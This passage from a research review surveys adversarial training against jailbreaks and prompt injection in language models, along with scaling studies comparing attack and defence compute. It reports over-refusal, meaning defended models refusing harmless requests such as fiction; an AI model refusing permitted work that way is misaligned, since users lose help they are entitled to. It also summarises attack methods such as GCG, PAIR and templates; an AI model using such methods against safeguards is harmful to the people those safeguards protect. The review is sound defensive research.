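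Giving the penalty R more weight makes the model more helpful but somewhat less resistant to attack. Hu and colleagues report that, when they tuned DAT to answer almost as many harmless requests as the original model, it still resisted diffusion prompts as well as earlier methods did, though those methods resisted them poorly.

Over-refusal also affects methods that train on real text. *CHASE* (2026) describes a model trained against prompts found by an attacking model, which reinforcement learning rewarded for successful attacks. The defended model also resisted other attacks, but it answered only 44.4% of the XSTest requests. It refused more than 70% of those that used figurative language or presented a safe topic as a game or story. Many jailbreaks use fictional settings, so the model had apparently learned to associate fiction itself with attacks.

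### Giving hard examples more weight

WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the prompts and the inner search unchanged. It gives more weight to the examples on which the model currently does worst. If example i has adversarial loss ℓᵢ, its weight in the update is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

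where T controls how strongly the weights favour high losses. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the weights are 27% and 73% when T = 2, and 45% and 55% when T = 10. In one version of WARDEN, the software recalculates T for every batch from a limit on how far the weights may move from equality. DSRM also reweights examples, but according to their effect on held-out data.

WARDEN helped most where the original method had left the model most vulnerable. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% when added to a variant of continuous training that uses no separate data to preserve helpfulness. Adding it to the standard version reduced the rate from 10.0% to about 5.7%.

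Some of the gains came with more refusals of harmless questions. On Llama3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate from 6.25% to zero, but the share of 40 simple harmless questions that the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. Another version kept that share at 100% but reduced the attack success rate only to 4.5%.

Reweighting can't add kinds of prompts that are missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks substantially different from those in training, and they didn't test WARDEN on diffusion prompts.

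### Why would perturbed embeddings protect against text?

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation of why training on vectors that match no text could help against real prompts. They study in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Each prompt in their analysis contains N examples of a linear rule and one new input. Training perturbs the embedding of each example by up to ε, where ε is again the size of a perturbation. The attacker later changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ. The expected error under attack is then at most

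$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. O(·) omits constant factors. If σ_min is 1, raising ε from 1 to 2 increases the denominator from 2 to 17, so stronger perturbations of the embeddings lower the bound on the error from attacks on the input.

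The proof simplifies the problem considerably. The model has one attention layer without the usual non-linear steps, the data follow a normal distribution, and training minimises an upper bound on the real objective from a special starting point. The attacker can change numbers by limited amounts but can't reword or translate anything, so the theory has little bearing on the gap in coverage that Hu and colleagues describe.

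A smaller upper bound on the error also doesn't guarantee a useful model. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, all predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows if the embedding matrix stays fixed. This is the regression equivalent of refusing every request, and the bound's O(1) term allows for the resulting error.

Fu and Wang used the theory to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values. Compared with continuous training, the results were mixed. On Llama-2-7B, ER-CAT reduced the success rate of a suffix search from 23.6% to 15.6% and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna-7B, it increased the success rate from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model's answers also rose, from 36.7% to 65.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, this win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, and it had been 86.0% before any adversarial training.

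These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new penalty, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it had in continuous training. That lower weight could explain the better answers from Vicuna. Fu and Wang tried several strengths of the penalty and found little difference, but they report no run with the penalty at zero and the other settings unchanged.

### Other ways to widen the coverage

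Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that the replies used in training are also too narrow. Most latent methods, and DAT, push the model towards a fixed harmful reply, but real attacks can produce role play, computer code or answers in another language as well as direct compliance.

Their inner search looks for several directions in an early layer that each cause a large change in a later layer, without aiming for a target reply. It scores the directions by the nuclear norm of the matrix of these changes, which is the sum of its singular values. This favours directions with different effects. For example, two changes of length 1 score 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The model then learns to refuse when each direction is applied. Chen and colleagues found that this search produced harmful replies with a wider range of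 meanings than earlier searches did. They also test a multilingual attack and use DAT as a baseline, so their experiments address a gap in the evaluation by Hu and colleagues.

*Latent Personality Alignment* describes a different approach, in which the training data mentions no harms. It applies latent adversarial training to 66 statements about personality traits, so that the model keeps to those traits under perturbation. Because this training includes none of the harmful requests used in the tests, the tests are a stricter check of whether resistance extends to prompts that training did not cover.

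Training with perturbed vectors doesn't always work better than training with ordinary text. *SecPO* (2026) reports tests on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is processing for someone else. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a fixed set of text examples, 1.8% of attacks succeeded. Six versions of the training used continuous perturbations and differed in where the perturbation was applied and how long the search ran. With these, between 2.2% and 7.0% of attacks succeeded.

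## Do larger models and more computation close the gap?

Larger models and more computation have narrowed the gap between attack and defence in some experiments but haven't closed it. In the main study, when both sides doubled their computation, attackers gained at every model size. Larger models needed less computation, relative to their pretraining, to reach a given level of resistance. The balance might therefore eventually favour defenders, but that forecast extrapolates from text classifiers much smaller than today's leading models.

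### Size without a defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. As classifiers, they had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion.

The six classification tasks included detecting spam and judging IMDB reviews. In Helpful and Harmless, models chose which of two conversations showed the more helpful or more harmless assistant. In PasswordMatch they judged whether two passwords were the same, and in WordLength they judged which of two words was longer. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5's chat versions refused harmful requests.

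All three attacks changed the input only by adding tokens to the end. RandomToken tried ten random tokens at a time until a set worked or the budget ran out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) used gradients to shortlist replacements for ten tokens and kept the best replacement at each step. BEAST added 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising candidates at each step. An attack counted as a success only if the model had answered correctly beforehand.

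Size alone did not reliably make models more resistant to attack. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and size made no difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted better on Harmless but not on Spam. The chat versions became steadily more resistant with size, but they had already been through safety training, so size may have helped mainly by making that training more effective.

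In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an early version of the study from July 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues found that varying the random seed and the pretraining checkpoint changed attack success at least as much as a tenfold change in model size did. They also found that a small model with adversarial training resisted attack better than a large model without it.

More computation helped the attacker much more predictably. The results roughly followed

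$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attack computation, and a and b are constants for each model and task. If a is 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds of success, which raises a 2% success rate to 3.9% and a 50% rate to 67%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra computation helped the attacker less.

### Repeated rounds of adversarial training

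In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked versions to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. They increased the GCG search from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training. Each GCG step tries 128 candidate replacements, so it takes far more computation than one ascent step on the embeddings.

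Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of resistance. But each round took more computation on a larger model, so the total computation was higher. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

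Howe and colleagues then moved GCG's tokens from the end of the input to 90% of the way through. Large Pythia models kept most of their resistance on Spam, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens were at the start, training did not reliably protect models of any size, though the team ran this test with only one seed because it took a lot of compute. Wang and Bansal's question-answering models were similarly sensitive to the position of adversarial text.

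Being larger did not always help when the attack differed from the one used in training. After training against GCG, models of all sizes resisted the weaker BEAST attack in proportion to their resistance to GCG. Training against RandomToken lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. The 2024 version had found the opposite, that only models above 100 million parameters gained strong protection. It used ten steps of GCG, while the later paper used up to 128, so the earlier result may have depended on a weak attack.

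### Attack computation against defence computation

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation GCG needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the results followed roughly straight lines, which means

$$A=c\,D^{s}$$

where A is the attack computation for one input, D is the total computation for adversarial training, s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence computation would force the attacker to double theirs. The measured slopes were below 1 at every model size.

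The paper plots the slopes without listing their values, so the table uses an invented slope of 0.8. Each side starts with one unit of its own computation, and the two units may differ in size.

| Defence computation | Attack computation needed for 2% success | Attacker's budget if it grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.03 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 1,024 |

After ten doublings, the attacker has four times the computation needed for a 2% success rate. If *a* = 1 in the earlier formula, the attack succeeds about 7.5% of the time. The attacker's advantage was even greater when the attack differed from the one used in training.

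A larger model can change the height of the line without changing its slope. Suppose c is five times as high for a larger model, so the attacker needs five times as much compute to overcome the same amount of adversarial training. The attacker still gains from every doubling, but needs more than eleven doublings to cancel the larger model's advantage. Howe and colleagues saw the line shift in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continues, attack will eventually require more compute than defence.

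This comparison leaves out the computation needed to pretrain the larger model. The omission matters only if a developer is building that model just for robustness.

The height of the line also determines which side uses more computation today. Adam Gleave, a co-author of the study, estimated in a talk that defence still took orders of magnitude more computation than attack (Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*). However, the developer runs adversarial training once, while the attacker needs more computation for each input. If training takes a million times as much computation as one attack, the two sides' totals are equal after a million attacks.

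A search that takes less computation could help the defender. A method that searches over tokens used at least 299 times as much computation as Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding methods. If training on embeddings protected these classifiers equally well, a developer could do 299 times as much training with the same computation. With a slope of 0.8, the attacker would then need about 96 times as much computation. Howe and colleagues suggest that such methods might also change the slope, but they did not test this.

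### How fast the cost of defence grows

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed data from Howe and colleagues to measure how the computation needed for defence changes with model size. The reanalysis covers Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale preregistered the method and decision rule before examining the outcomes.

The cost is the computation for adversarial training, including the search for adversarial examples, until a 128-step GCG attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. The success rate must still be that low at the next test, and accuracy on unattacked text must stay within two points of its starting value. Canale fitted

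$$B(N)=k\,N^{\alpha}$$

where B is this cost, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. Because every Pythia model read the same amount of text, pretraining cost is proportional to N. An α below 1 therefore means that defence takes a shrinking share of pretraining cost as models grow.

| Task | Estimated α | 95% interval | Interval adjusted for eight analyses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
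| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | Scaling helps |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | Scaling helps |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | Undetermined |

Scaling counted as helping only if the whole adjusted interval was below 0.9, and WordLength narrowly missed this threshold. On Spam, the main task, a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defence computation but only about 38% as many training examples. As a share of pretraining computation, defence computation fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

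These exponents support the claim that increasing model size shifts the balance towards the defender. A 128-step GCG attack takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, while defending against it takes only about four times as much on Spam. However, an attacker could run more than 128 steps, and the slopes from Howe and colleagues show that extra steps help the attacker more than equal growth in training helps the defender.

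The training procedure also changed with model size, which weakens the result. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks used in training strengthened more slowly for the smaller models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the smaller models' costs and made α look too low. The four smallest models all trained for the same number of rounds, but the α estimated from them, 0.25, has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

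At every model size and on all four tasks, training against RandomToken failed to bring the success rate of a different attack, GCG, down to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so no exponent can be estimated for the compute needed to reach 10%.

A low exponent for small models may also not hold for large ones. Canale proves that if the total cost is a sum of several power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates the cost for large ones. For example, suppose the cost is

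$$N^{0.4}+0.01\,N^{1.2}$$

with N measured in units of the smallest model. Between N = 1 and N = 100, the cost rises from about 1 to 8.8, which gives an exponent of 0.47. Extending that line to N = 10,000 predicts a cost of about 77, but the true cost is 671, because the second term has taken over.

On Spam, the exponent appeared to rise with size, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Canale saw a clearer rise in a separate study of Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The exponent for correcting risky answers to questions on topics such as power-seeking was 0.48 across all sizes and 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The study didn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, which Canale had explored but dropped before registering the plan.

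### What an attack success rate hides

An attack success rate usually measures how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of attempts. If the limit is ten, a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth both count as broken. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much computation an attack needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests. Computer security has a similar measure called the work factor, the effort needed to break a system.

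They tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates. Each cell shows the computation, in trillions of operations, needed to reach 50% attack success, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

| Model size | GCG | Rewording (PAIR) | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 / 99% | 15.5 / 99% | 8.2 / 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 / 81% | 33.9 / 97% | 13.4 / 98% |
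| 7 billion | 399.7 / 73% | 38.9 / 97% | 22.8 / 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the resources needed to reach a 50% attack success rate rose 20-fold with GCG and 2.8-fold with templates. Success rates for templates and PAIR hardly changed, so those rates don't reflect the increase. But the increase for GCG offers little protection if the attacker can use templates, which needed about a seventeenth of the resources on the largest model.

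Much of the increase for GCG comes from running a larger model. The increase for templates may look small because the totals include an 8-billion-parameter judge that grades every reply. By the paper's formula and typical text lengths, one template attempt on the smallest model takes about 0.25 trillion operations for the reply and 32 trillion for the grading. That total exceeds the 8.2 trillion in the table, so the published figures aren't fully consistent. Still, grading takes the same amount of computation whatever the target's size, and an attacker who reads the replies can skip it. Without grading, the computation for one template attempt would rise roughly in line with model size.

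An attacker may also be able to avoid searching on a large model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG endings on a small open model and used them against Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate levelled off as more computation was used on the small model. The paper identifies the small model as Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results, but as a different model with 8 billion parameters in its description of the experiment.

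Extra safety training didn't make every attack harder either. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was trained with reinforcement learning against adversarial prompts in natural language. PAIR's success rate was lower against this model than against ordinary Qwen3-4B (75% compared with 98%), but GCG's was higher (67% compared with 36%). As with the other chat models, protection depended on which prompts the training covered.

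### From small classifiers to frontier models

The scaling results for adversarial training come from classifiers that choose between two answers, tested against attackers who can only insert tokens. A chat model can produce many kinds of harmful reply, and attackers can rephrase the whole request. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 interview with Gleave, the main techniques against frontier models are social engineering and pressure. Howe and colleagues tested chat models with up to 14 billion parameters but didn't adversarially train them. Their slopes therefore can't be used to predict how much computation it would take to defend a frontier model.

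*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) found that, for image models, extra computation brought smaller gains in adversarial training than in ordinary training. This suggests caution about expecting more computation to close the gap in language models.

General capability is a poor predictor of how well current models resist attacks. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that capability scores explain only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models, and credits the gains in resistance to investment in defences. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure.

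The choice of attacker can make this relationship look stronger or weaker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A test that uses the same attacking model every year could therefore make newer models look safer than they would be against a newer attacker.

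The cost of an attack varies widely even among leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. These figures measure each developer's safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much adversarial training contributed.

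Other defences could change the balance even if the slopes stay the same. Gleave had been pessimistic about defence until recently but was relatively optimistic by July 2026, partly because of models that reason before answering and systems that monitor their reasoning and internal states, according to the interview. More adversarial training may also make reasoning more useful as a defence, a benefit that Howe and colleagues do not count in their comparison. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that process both images and text, and found that extra computation while answering added more resistance when the model was already robust.
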